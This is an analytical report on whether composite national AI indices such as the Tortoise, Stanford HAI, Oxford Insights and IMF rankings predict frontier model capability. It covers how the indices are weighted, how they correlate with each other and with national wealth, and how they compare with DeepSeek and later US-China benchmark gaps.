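# Whether composite national AI scores predict frontier capability and strategic outcomes

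## What are composite national AI scores, and what would it mean for one to predict something?

A composite national AI score is a single number that sums up how a country stands in artificial intelligence. Its publisher collects many statistics, such as counts of research papers, private investment, supercomputers, AI laws and internet speeds. It converts them to a common scale, decides how much each should count, and averages them into a composite index. Each statistic is called an indicator, and publishers usually group related indicators into pillars, such as research or infrastructure. The United Nations has used the same technique since 1990 for the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income.

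AI indices are now numerous enough that researchers have begun to catalogue them. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of AI development and adoption from indices of governance, ethics and democratic values, and lists only a few that cover both.

Four indices matter most for comparing countries worldwide. Two are scale indices, which mostly count totals of AI activity. They are the Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media started and The Observer now publishes, and the Global AI Vibrancy Tool of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), at least in the view that does not adjust for population. The other two are readiness indices, which mostly score the conditions for using AI well. They are the Government AI Readiness Index of the consultancy Oxford Insights and the AI Preparedness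 Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

The indices have similar names, but their publishers set out to measure different things. Tortoise measures "AI capacity", which Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* explains as a country's ability to contribute to the global AI boom and to profit from it. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as "the level of activity, development, and impact of AI technologies within a country". The Oxford index assesses how well governments are placed to adopt and govern AI, according to CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*. The IMF measures the preparedness of whole economies, which it concedes is hard to do because it is still uncertain which institutions an economy needs for AI.

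| Index | Publisher | Countries | What the publisher says it measures | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media, now The Observer | 93 | "AI capacity": ability to contribute to and profit from the AI boom | Sixth, 2025 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | 36 | Activity, development and impact of AI in a country | November 2025, with data through 2024 |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 195 | How well governments can adopt and govern AI | 2025 |
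| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 174 | Preparedness in digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks | 2023 |

None of these editions is very recent. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026) promised an update of the Vibrancy Tool by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December 2026, and the newest release was still the one that *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) documented. In late October 2026, the Oxford Insights website still listed the 2025 index as its latest. Taiwan News reports that the Global AI Index covers 93 countries and uses 108 indicators from 24 sources, and Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*, a summary focused on Slovenia, identifies the release as the sixth edition.

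No publisher in the table defines its index as a forecast of which country will build the best AI models, but their publicity goes further than their definitions. In a press text that SecurityInformed carried, Tortoise's editor Alexi Mostrous promoted the 2024 edition as a ranking that "shows who's winning in AI, who's losing, and why". Stanford HAI headlined its announcement *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), and in it project manager Nestor Maslej hoped the tool would help people ground "geopolitical AI narratives in fact".

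Other people then use the rankings. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, printed the 2024 Tortoise ranking beside a discussion of national security as a reason to build domestic AI. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2025), who is especially concerned with Latin America, notes that governments and development institutions rely on such rankings, and argues that they often give a distorted view of what countries can do. A reader who takes a high rank as evidence of national power is making a prediction that can be checked, whether or not the publisher made one. The IMF did not set out to make that prediction, so it would be unfair to fault the IMF if it fails.

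### How a score comes together

Stanford is the best example because it documents its arithmetic in full. Fattorini and colleagues start with 42 indicators in eight pillars and calculate the score in three steps.

The first step puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100. The country with the lowest value gets 0, the country with the highest gets 100, and the rest fall in between in proportion:

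*rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)*

The second step averages the rescaled indicators within each pillar. Every indicator has a weight from 0 to 10:

*pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × rescaled value) ÷ sum of indicator weights*

The third step repeats the operation one level up, with a weight from 0 to 10 for every pillar:

*overall score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) ÷ sum of pillar weights*

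For 2023, this procedure gave the United States 70.06 points. China came second, and the United Kingdom came third with 27.21. The IMF's method is simpler. It rescales its sub-indicators to a range of 0 to 1 in the same way, averages them within each of four dimensions, and then takes the unweighted average of the four.

Every step in the Stanford procedure is mechanical except the choice of weights. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed a set, and the tool uses the median of their proposals by default. Research and development received 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion each received 2, and diversity 1. Stanford HAI says the defaults reflect its team's assessment, and visitors to the site can use sliders to set their own weights.

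The weights also reflect both importance and data quality. For example, the team considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave both lower weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. It gave three indicators a weight of zero for the same reason, so 39 of the 42 count by default. A user who sees only the final score therefore cannot tell whether a low weight reflects little importance or poor data on something that matters.

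Multiplying the two layers of weights shows how much each indicator contributes to the overall score. The number of notable machine learning models, the indicator closest to frontier capability, has the highest weight in the research pillar (9 of 70), and research makes up 10 of the 35 pillar points. The model count therefore accounts for about 3.7% of the overall score, slightly less than median internet speed. Having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, accounts for 4.4%.

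Rescaling matters as much as weighting. The United States produced 61 notable models in 2023 and China produced 15. If the lowest country in the sample produced none, China's 15 models are rescaled to about 25 and add roughly 0.9 points to its overall score. When one country leads by a wide margin, the others get low rescaled values that are nearly the same. Internet speeds vary less between countries, so they can separate middle-ranking countries far more effectively than model counts do, even though the two indicators have about the same nominal weight.

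Rescaling also makes the score relative, which matters when comparing years. A country can double its output and still lose points if the leader triples its own.

Where a country has no figure for an indicator, Fattorini and colleagues use that year's median, which pulls poorly documented countries towards the middle. They normally require countries to have 70% of the data, averaged over three years, but made exceptions for six strategically important countries, including Russia and Saudi Arabia. They advise caution with those results.

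They also advise against reading much into small differences in rank. Third and tenth place in 2023 were only about nine points apart, so slight changes in the weights could reorder the countries between them.

### What an average lets a country make up for

A weighted average allows compensation: strength in one pillar cancels weakness in another. Consider two invented countries and an index with three pillars.

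| | Research (weight 10) | Economy (weight 5) | Policy (weight 5) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 30 | 100 | 42.5 |
| Country B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Country A's score is (10 × 20 + 5 × 30 + 5 × 100) ÷ 20, or 42.5. Country B's is (10 × 60 + 5 × 40 + 5 × 0) ÷ 20, or 40. Country B has three times the research score and a stronger economy, and it ranks lower only because it scores 0 on policy while Country A scores 100.

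The weights determine how many points in one category make up for a point lost in another. In the example, two points of policy make up for one point of research. Under Stanford's default weights, it takes two and a half points of policy and governance to make up for one point of research and development.

Letting strength in one kind of activity offset weakness in another is reasonable enough for someone who wants a general picture of how much is going on in a country. It suits the training of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, much less well. A frontier lab, an organisation that trains such models, needs chips, engineers, data and money together, so a country without the chips cannot make up the shortage with legislation.

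### What counts as a prediction

Predictive validity is the degree to which a published score matches an outcome measured independently later. Agreement with an outcome from the same date is weaker evidence. A 2024 ranking that matches the models countries had in 2024 may be a good description, but it has not predicted anything. The distinction matters particularly for AI because the data are already old by the time a ranking is published. Stanford's ranking for 2023 came out in November 2024, and its ranking for 2024 came out in November 2025.

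A fair test of whether a score predicts something must use the score as it was originally published. Stanford's tool ranks countries for every year back to 2017, but the 2024 release applies its own weights to the earlier years. The people who chose those weights knew how those years had turned out, so the recalculated rankings can't be used as forecasts.

Publishers also revise their methods between editions, which makes changes in rank hard to interpret. Tortoise covered 62 countries in 2023, 83 in 2024 and 93 in the sixth edition. Fattorini and colleagues counted 122 indicators in the index as it stood in 2024, while Taiwan News reports 108 for the newest edition. Taiwan climbed five places to 16th in that edition. Some of the climb may reflect real progress and some the new method, but the published rank does not show how much is due to each.

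The outcome must also be something the score doesn't already include. Policy capacity and governance are two of the Oxford index's six pillars, so countries strong in them get higher scores. CADE's summary of the index nevertheless presents as a key finding that governance matters more than technology alone, since high-scoring countries tend to have clear national strategies and accountability structures. That pattern would appear even if strategies had no effect on how governments use AI.

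Stanford's tool has a subtler version of the problem. Notable models and three indicators about foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) make up about 7% of the overall score, so checking the 2023 ranking against 2023 models would partly check the ranking against itself. A check against 2026 models would avoid this problem, because past output is legitimate evidence about future output, but it would leave open whether the other 93% of the score improves the prediction.

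A score should therefore be compared with a baseline, a simple rival forecast that it has to beat. The baseline could be last year's outcome, national income, or a single well-chosen indicator. Researchers often compare orderings with a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same countries agree. Suppose an index and income per person both have a rank correlation of 0.8 with AI use two years later. The index would have predictive validity in the literal sense, but no practical value as a forecast, because anyone can look up income per person.

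Predictions of frontier capability are especially hard to test because so few countries have it. Most of the 195 countries in the Oxford index have no frontier lab and are unlikely to get one soon, so a rank correlation across all of them mostly measures how well the index orders countries that are tied at zero. Ranking the United States and China at the top is weak evidence of predictive power, since almost any count of AI activity would do the same. It would be more informative to count the highly ranked countries that turned out to have no frontier model, and to check whether the gaps in scores were proportional to the gaps in capability.

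Even if a score passed all of these tests, a government could not use it to work out how to improve. Hospital visits predict illness, but avoiding hospitals does not make people healthier. Fattorini and colleagues suggest that closely ranked countries can improve their standing through active policies. That is true of their standing, but the claim that their capability would also improve needs separate evidence.

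### Measuring the frontier in months

A test also needs a good measure of the outcome. For frontier capability, that measure is usually built from benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, scored by the share a model gets right. A single benchmark works badly for comparing countries over several years, because early models fail nearly everything on a hard benchmark, later models solve nearly everything on an easy one, and scores at either extreme barely distinguish one model from another. Developers also report results on different benchmarks, so two models may have none in common.

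One solution comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. The idea is to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together, on one scale. In its simplest form:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The more its ability exceeds the difficulty, the closer its chance of success gets to 100%.

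A hypothetical example shows how this links models that took different tests. Model X scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one. We can set its ability at 0 because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. The formula then gives the easy benchmark a difficulty of about -2.2 and the hard one about 0.85. Model Y took only the hard benchmark and scored 60%, which implies an ability of about 1.25. From that, the formula predicts that Y would score about 97% on the easy benchmark. In practice, analysts fit hundreds of results at once to find the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce them.

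Once every model's ability is on the same scale, an analyst can plot the ability of the world's best model over time alongside that of one country's best model. The frontier lag is the number of months by which the country's best model trails the world's best. For example, if a country's best model reaches an ability of 1.25 in October, and the world's best model first reached that level in March of the same year, the country's lag in October is seven months.

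A country's lag grows by one month for every month it releases nothing new, then drops on the day of its next release. Readings taken just before and just after a release can therefore support opposite conclusions, so an average over a year or more is safer than a single reading.

Other measures of the gap are harder to convert into months. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and it turns the votes into ratings much like chess ratings. The web version of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the top US model at 1,503 in 2026 and the top Chinese model at 1,464. On the standard chess scale, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the leading model in about 56% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. That lead would equal about four months if the top rating rose ten points a month, and about eight months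 if it rose five.

Measuring the lag in months also has weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to popular benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its performance on ordinary work. Labs also keep some of their strongest models private, so the lag between public releases may understate or overstate the real gap between two countries' best models. The lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since a country's labs may be close behind in mathematics and further behind in long programming tasks. Still, unlike a composite score, a lag in months has a meaning that does not depend on anyone's choice of weights.

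### Building, using and gaining an advantage

"Doing well in AI" covers at least three outcomes, and a score could predict one of them and fail on the others.

Building frontier models is the narrowest outcome. The natural measures are whether a country has a frontier lab and, if it does, how long its frontier lag is. The scale indices are the plausible predictors because they count models, research and investment.

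Using AI is different from building it, since people and companies can use models that someone else built. The most direct measure of use is the adoption rate, the share of a country's working-age people who use generative AI. The stated purposes of the readiness indices come closer to measuring use, though the fit is imperfect. Oxford Insights focuses on governments, and a country's civil service may be slow to adopt tools that its population already uses daily. Stanford's tool is even further from measuring use. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the percentage of businesses that use AI, but dropped it because the surveys covered too few countries.

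Strategic advantage, meaning military, cyber or diplomatic gains from AI, is probably the outcome that readers of power rankings care about most, and it is the hardest to observe. It has no equivalent of a benchmark. Governments keep many of the relevant capabilities secret, and some may never be tested in public. A country can also have leverage without a frontier lab, for instance by making chips that every lab needs, or have an excellent lab whose models its armed forces barely use. Tests of whether the indices predict strategic advantage therefore have to use partial substitutes, such as assessments of cyber power or records of which countries set the terms of international agreements, and these substitutes need as much scrutiny as the indices.

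## Do the scores agree with one another, or mainly reflect national wealth?

Of the four main indices, two measure scale and two measure readiness. A country that scores well on one index usually scores well on the other index of the same type, but scores on one type don't predict scores on the other well. Readiness scores also correlate strongly with national wealth, while scale scores correlate with it much less, at least when wealth is measured as income per person.

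Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared the four indices with a fifth, the Going Digital toolkit of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers digital development in general. The comparison uses the Pearson correlation, which has the same range as a rank correlation but is calculated from the scores instead of the ranks. It is 1 when the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.

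The ten pairs of indices had an average correlation of 0.47. Two indices correlated at that level share only about 22% of their variation. Adding two indices of AI governance lowered the average to 0.33. In March 2026 the Inter-American Development Bank published a peer-reviewed version, *Are We Ready for AI?*, with the same averages.

### Two families of scores

The same pattern appears in the overall scores and in groups of indicators with similar names, but the averages don't show it. All the correlations below come from Levy Yeyati.

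| Pair of indices | Overall score | Innovation and research | Infrastructure | Talent and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise and Stanford (both scale) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Oxford and IMF (both readiness) | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Stanford and IMF (one of each) | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Stanford's tool differs most from the readiness indices, and Tortoise's index falls somewhere in between. On infrastructure, for example, Tortoise's scores correlate about as well with the IMF's (0.62) as with Stanford's. This pattern also doesn't match the categories of the Portulans Institute, which groups Stanford's tool with the Oxford and IMF indices under AI development and adoption, and puts Tortoise's in a mixed group. Grouping indices by subject therefore does not show which ones give similar results.

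Size probably explains much of the split. The number of AI papers from a country equals papers per person multiplied by population, so a large country can lead on totals with modest output per person. Readiness indicators are mostly rates or ratings, such as internet access or the quality of laws, which don't grow with population. India and Estonia show the effect in opposite directions:

| Country | Tortoise (83 countries) | Stanford (36) | Oxford (183) | IMF (174) |
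|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 23 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| India | 10 | 4 | 45 | 65 |
| Estonia | 32 | 32 | 21 | 5 |

Levy Yeyati reports that China's rank varies by 31 places across the seven indices. Both extremes come from the governance indices. China ranks first of 40 countries on the AGILE Index, which evaluates AI governance, and 32nd of 138 on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which concentrates on human rights. But these ranks are hard to compare because the lists differ so much in length, and China is in the top quarter of all seven. The 27-place difference between the scale indices and the IMF's index matters more, because a reader could read any of the four main indices as a ranking of AI power.

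How closely the indices agree depends on how they define their sub-scores, as well as on size. The innovation sub-scores of six indices correlate at only 0.58 on average, which Levy Yeyati takes as a sign that the indices disagree even when they measure similar things. However, sub-scores with similar names can cover quite different things. The IMF's innovation pillar also covers economic integration, while Stanford's research pillar counts outputs such as notable models, which may partly explain why the two correlate at only 0.02. *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank study (Mandon, 2025), notes that including economic integration may understate China's position, because tariffs and limits on the movement of capital and labour count against it.

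The exact correlations need some caution because a few extreme countries can dominate a correlation of raw scores, and the United States is very extreme. In the Stanford scores that Levy Yeyati used, it leads the third-placed United Kingdom by 47 points, while fewer than 19 points separate the United Kingdom from Estonia in 32nd place. If 35 countries had uncorrelated scores on two indices, adding one country ten standard deviations above their mean on both would raise the correlation from zero to about 0.74. So part of the 0.88 correlation between Tortoise and Stanford reflects the American lead on both, and the figure is weaker evidence of agreement about the countries in the middle.

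The samples also differ. The correlation between Stanford and the IMF uses at most 36 countries, most of them active in AI, while Oxford and the IMF have well over a hundred in common. Levy Yeyati warns against comparing correlations across such different samples. A narrower range of countries usually lowers a correlation. If the spread of scores halved and the scatter around the line stayed the same, 0.93 would fall to about 0.78, still well above 0.32. The 0.32 estimate is also imprecise, and with 36 countries its conventional 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.59.

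The average correlation of 0.33 across seven indices is less reliable than the average of 0.47 across five. Levy Yeyati writes that the Global Index on Responsible AI barely correlates with the others, but the paper's appendix shows correlations of 0.58 to 0.83 between that index's sub-scores and the matching Oxford and IMF sub-scores. Overall scores are rarely almost uncorrelated when their sub-scores correlate this strongly, so the index's overall figures may contain an error.

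### Why another study found a single factor

Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (July 2026). They compared five measures across about 149 countries and concluded that all five track one underlying factor, which they call national AI capacity. Their main evidence is a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93.

Test designers use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the questions in a test measure the same thing. When all the measures are on a common scale, it depends only on how many there are (*k*) and on their average correlation (*r*):

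*alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

With five measures, an alpha of 0.93 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.73, well above Levy Yeyati's 0.47. But five measures with an average correlation of 0.47 would still have an alpha of about 0.82, which researchers commonly regard as good. Some of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from reporting agreement in two different statistics.

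A high alpha also doesn't prove that there is only one factor. Suppose four indices form two pairs, with correlations of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 between them. The average correlation is 0.5 and alpha is 0.80, even though the indices fall into two groups. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also looked for the single weighted combination of their five measures that captures the most variation. It captured about 76%, which is better evidence than alpha alone that one factor dominates those measures.

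The choice of measures explains most of the remaining difference. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used the Oxford and IMF indices, a United Nations index of digital government, fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, and their own composite of Stanford data on private investment, publications, talent and policy initiatives. They did not include the Tortoise index or Stanford's overall vibrancy score. Four of their five measures concern readiness, digital government or connectivity. Levy Yeyati also found that readiness indices agree closely with each other. The only pair that both studies report is Oxford and the IMF, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.93.

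The indices agree partly because they measure some of the same things. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the Oxford and United Nations indices overlap on infrastructure and skills, and those two correlate at 0.89, slightly more than Oxford and the IMF do. Broadband subscriptions and online government services are not measures of AI. If they share a factor with the AI indices, "digital development" would describe that factor at least as well as "AI capacity".

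### How disagreement limits prediction

Two scores that disagree can't both predict the same outcome very well. If we know how strongly two scores correlate with each other, and how strongly one of them correlates with an outcome, we can calculate the highest correlation that the other could have with that outcome:

*highest possible correlation = a × b + √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))*

Here *a* is the correlation between the two scores, and *b* is the correlation between the better score and the outcome. Suppose Stanford's scores correlated at 0.9 with a measure of frontier capability. The IMF's scores correlate with Stanford's at 0.32, so their correlation with that measure could be at most 0.32 × 0.9 + √(0.8976 × 0.19), or about 0.70.

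The formula comes from geometry. If we treat each set of scores as an arrow, the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The correlation of 0.32 between the IMF and Stanford scores corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees, and a correlation of 0.9 between the Stanford scores and the outcome corresponds to about 26 degrees. The angle between the IMF and outcome arrows is smallest when the outcome arrow lies directly between the other two. That angle is about 45 degrees, so the IMF scores can correlate with the outcome at no more than about 0.70.

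That is the best case. Under the same assumptions, the IMF's scores could have a correlation with the outcome as low as about -0.12. If the two scores predicted the outcome equally well, neither could have a correlation with it above about 0.81.

The limit holds only when all the correlations cover the same countries, and it depends on the estimated correlations. If the true correlation between the Stanford and IMF scores were 0.59, the top of the interval above, the limit would rise from 0.70 to 0.88. The limit also applies to only one outcome at a time. If the two families predicted different outcomes, we should expect a low correlation between them.

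The Oxford and IMF readiness indices are so similar that if Oxford's scores correlated at 0.9 with an outcome, the IMF's would have to correlate with it at 0.68 or more. We can therefore learn a good deal about one index from evidence about the other, but very little about Stanford's tool.

### How much of a score is wealth?

The two families also differ in how closely they follow income. Levy Yeyati correlated each index's innovation sub-score with gross domestic product (GDP) per person, then regressed the overall scores on income per person and on whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean.

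| Index | Correlation of its innovation sub-score with income | Variation in overall score that income and region explain |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.01 | 3% |
| Tortoise | 0.37 | 18% |
| Oxford | 0.59 | 39% |
| IMF | 0.70 | 43% |

In the regressions, a country with twice the income per person scores about five points higher out of 100 on the Oxford and IMF indices. On Stanford's index, it scores about one point higher, a difference that is not statistically significant.

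Levy Yeyati calls the correlations with income "mostly rather weak" and concludes that a country need not be rich to be ready for AI. The description fits Stanford's scores but not the IMF's, and in a note to the paper's regression table, Levy Yeyati describes the link between income and most of the indices as strong. The notes to a regional comparison in the same paper also give a total of 364 countries for the Oxford index, about twice as many as it covers, so some countries probably appear more than once in the data.

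Two other studies find that the IMF's scores follow national development much more closely than Levy Yeyati's regressions suggest. Mandon compared the scores with economic complexity, a measure of how much specialised knowledge an economy contains. Economists infer it from the variety and sophistication of a country's exports, and Mandon combined it with a similar measure based on research papers. Across 125 countries, the combined measure had a correlation of 0.89 with the IMF score, so it accounts for 79% of the variation in that score. Rich countries usually have more complex economies, though complexity isn't the same as income.

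The correlation was lower, at 0.67, among 69 middle-income countries. Mandon suggests that policy makes more difference in these countries because their governments can afford ambitious digital programmes. That is plausible, but comparing countries with similar incomes tends to lower a correlation regardless of policy. Mandon weighted countries by population in that calculation, so China and India strongly influenced the result.

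The IMF score is also associated with countries' earlier development. Mandon tested 67 historical, political and economic characteristics to see which appeared most consistently in models that explain the score. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the most consistent, and all were associated with higher scores in 2023. Because these 1960 conditions can't reflect preparation for generative AI, the score probably captures general development to a large extent.

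Mandon focuses mainly on countries that score higher than their economic complexity predicts, and identifies 24 of these "overperformers", including Singapore, Rwanda and China. The United States isn't one, because its score is about what its complexity predicts. Mandon treats the index as a measure of preparedness to adopt AI, separate from leadership in inventing it, which China and the United States dominate. Anyone who used the list of overperformers to look for frontier capability would overlook the United States, even though it leads the frontier.

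In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, a summary for a general audience, Mandon describes scores above the prediction as "the fingerprints of deliberate policy choices". The method can't establish this, because the gap between actual and predicted scores contains everything that economic complexity leaves out, including data errors and national features that no recent government chose. Mandon also names regulation and ethics as the top driver of overperformance in every income group, but in the study's own breakdown, digital infrastructure contributes more than regulation among upper-middle-income overperformers. Regulation and ethics also make up a quarter of the IMF score, so a country that improves its rules gains points whether or not anyone uses more AI as a result.

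*Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) comes closest to testing what the IMF's pillars add to other information about a country. Shin combined three of the four pillars into one factor, leaving out human capital because another measure in the analysis already covered it. The factor had a rank correlation of 0.85 with countries' income groups. Within each group, however, a country near the top of the range scored 2.4 to 3.2 times as high on the factor as one near the bottom, so the pillars contain information beyond a country's broad income group.

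It is less clear whether that information is useful. Shin used the pillars to help explain GDP per person in 144 countries. Physical capital per person explained 90.7% of the variation, adding human capital raised this to 92.7%, and adding the IMF's AI preparedness pillars raised it only to 93.2%. These gains depend on the order in which the variables are added, because human capital and AI preparedness overlap and the first one added is credited with the variation they both explain. When Shin divided the credit evenly, the AI pillars contributed slightly more than human capital did. Either way, both contributions were small next to that of physical capital, and Shin was explaining national income, not anything a country does with AI.

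The scores may also reflect quality of government. Shin cites a 2026 study by A. B. Brik, *Measuring governance or wealth?*, which found that AI readiness indices track both wealth and quality of governance so closely that they can't be assumed to add information beyond income. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found that readiness was still associated with better digital government after controlling for income per person, but their readiness measures already include digital government.

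A proper test would ask how well a score predicts an outcome among countries with the same income. The partial correlation answers that question:

*partial correlation = (s − p × q) ÷ √((1 − p²) × (1 − q²))*

In this formula, *s* is the correlation between score and outcome, *p* the correlation between score and income, and *q* the correlation between outcome and income. Suppose a readiness score correlates with income at 0.85, roughly what Shin found, and a later measure of AI use also does so at 0.85. If the score and AI use correlated at 0.80, the score would seem to account for 64% of the variation in use. But the partial correlation would be only 0.28, so the score would account for about 8% of the variation that income leaves unexplained.

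Total GDP would be a fairer comparison for the scale indices than income per person, because the indices and total GDP both grow with population. India, for example, has low income per person but one of the world's five largest economies, and it ranks fourth on Stanford's tool. Neither Levy Yeyati nor Mandon compares the scale indices with total GDP. Without that comparison, the near-zero correlation between Stanford's research scores and income per person does not show that the scale indices measure more than the size of an economy.

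## Did the scores anticipate DeepSeek and China's approach to the frontier?

The Tortoise and Stanford indices correctly ranked China second to the United States, but they made it look much further behind than its best models proved to be. The Oxford and IMF indices put more than 20 countries ahead of China. Those rankings were a poor guide to frontier models, though neither publisher offered them as one. A national score could not have identified DeepSeek in particular, but it could have suggested that China was close enough to produce a rival to the best American models. Stanford's announcement, two months before DeepSeek-R1, suggested that China was not that close.

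### China's scores before January 2025

| Index and edition | China's rank | China's score | US score | China's score as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise, 2024 | 2nd of 83 | 54 | 100 | 54% |
| Stanford, November 2024 (data for 2023) | 2nd of 36 | 40.17 | 70.06 | 57% |
| Oxford, 2024 | 23rd of 188 | 72.01 | 87.03 | 83% |
| IMF, 2023 | 30th of 174 | 0.635 | 0.771 | 82% |

The Tortoise scores come from Raconteur and the Stanford scores from Fattorini and colleagues. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, lists the Oxford scores and the IMF rank, and *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) gives the exact IMF scores. Haag's note appeared nine months after DeepSeek-R1 but still used the Stanford scores for 2023 and labelled them as 2025 data.

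The percentages in the last column depend on where each scale has its zero. China has over 80% of the American score on the readiness indices and under 60% on the scale indices, but this doesn't mean the readiness indices came closer to the truth about the gap. A country gets zero on the IMF's index only if it comes last in the world on every indicator, so most scores are well above zero and fairly close together. By the same calculation, France had 90% of the American score.

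China's low rank on the IMF index reflects what the index measures. Its indicators include the openness of the economy, how freely companies set wages, and "voice and accountability", which concerns political freedoms. A company can train a frontier model in a country that does badly on all three. The documentation for the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* confirms that the index is about adopting AI, not inventing it, and advises against using it to rank countries.

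Oxford Insights has a similar defence, since its subject is government. But even there, China's rank sometimes didn't match its government's use of AI. An early edition ranked China 20th but, according to DataIQ, also noted that Chinese central and local governments were already using AI in public services.

Stanford's staff, by contrast, drew conclusions about the race between the United States and China. Stanford HAI announced the new ranking on 21 November 2024 with a section headed "China in Second, But Falling Behind". The text described the two countries as former competitors and added that "the U.S. is quickly pulling away". Ray Perrault, who directed the AI Index's steering committee, said in ABC News' *US ahead in AI innovation, easily surpassing China in Stanford's new ranking* that "the gap is actually widening".

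This was based on a comparison of AI activity in the United States and China. According to Fattorini and colleagues, the two countries were fairly close in research and investment in 2017, and the United States took the lead in 2018. In 2023, the United States had $67.2 billion in private AI investment and 61 notable models, while China had $7.8 billion and 15. But China granted nearly three times as many AI patents. Perrault attributed the widening gap to American spending on creating and funding companies.

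These statements described 2023 and were not strictly forecasts. But "falling behind" implies a widening gap, and a policymaker who read it in late 2024 would reasonably have expected the best Chinese models to trail by more in 2025.

### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and training strengthened the patterns that led to correct answers.

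OpenAI had previewed o1, the first prominent model of this kind, only four months earlier, and had not published its method. DeepSeek reported results close to o1's. It also described its method and released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough computing power could run R1 or build on it.

The result surprised observers because US export controls had barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips since 2022. The cost DeepSeek reported was also low, at less than $6 million of rented chip time for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. That figure excluded earlier experiments and salaries. A week after the release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value in a day.

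Parts of the Stanford score may still have been right despite R1's success. Haag reports that experts treat DeepSeek as evidence about China's ability to train models, which reveals little about its computing infrastructure, its investment or the spread of AI through its economy. The Vibrancy Tool covers all of those, and the United States may well have been pulling ahead in several of them. This defends the score as a description of activity, but it doesn't justify inferring from activity, as the announcement did, that the United States was leaving China behind overall.

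### How large is the gap now?

Two prominent measurements from spring 2026 seem to contradict each other. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, the lead has changed hands several times since, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%. Stanford HAI's own summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), puts this under the heading "The Lead Evaporates".

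The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model the center had evaluated, but about eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. The 2.7% matches the gap between the top American and Chinese ratings (1,503 and 1,464) on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But the percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero on this rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, without changing any predicted vote.

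The two results could both be right. If the top rating rises by five points a month, the 39-point lead equals about eight months of progress, even though it looks tiny as a percentage.

The measurements also test different things. Two good models may both satisfy Arena's voters on an everyday question. CAISI counted how many difficult tasks each model solved on benchmarks in five domains. The results below are the percentages of tasks that V4 and two American models solved.

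| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
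| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
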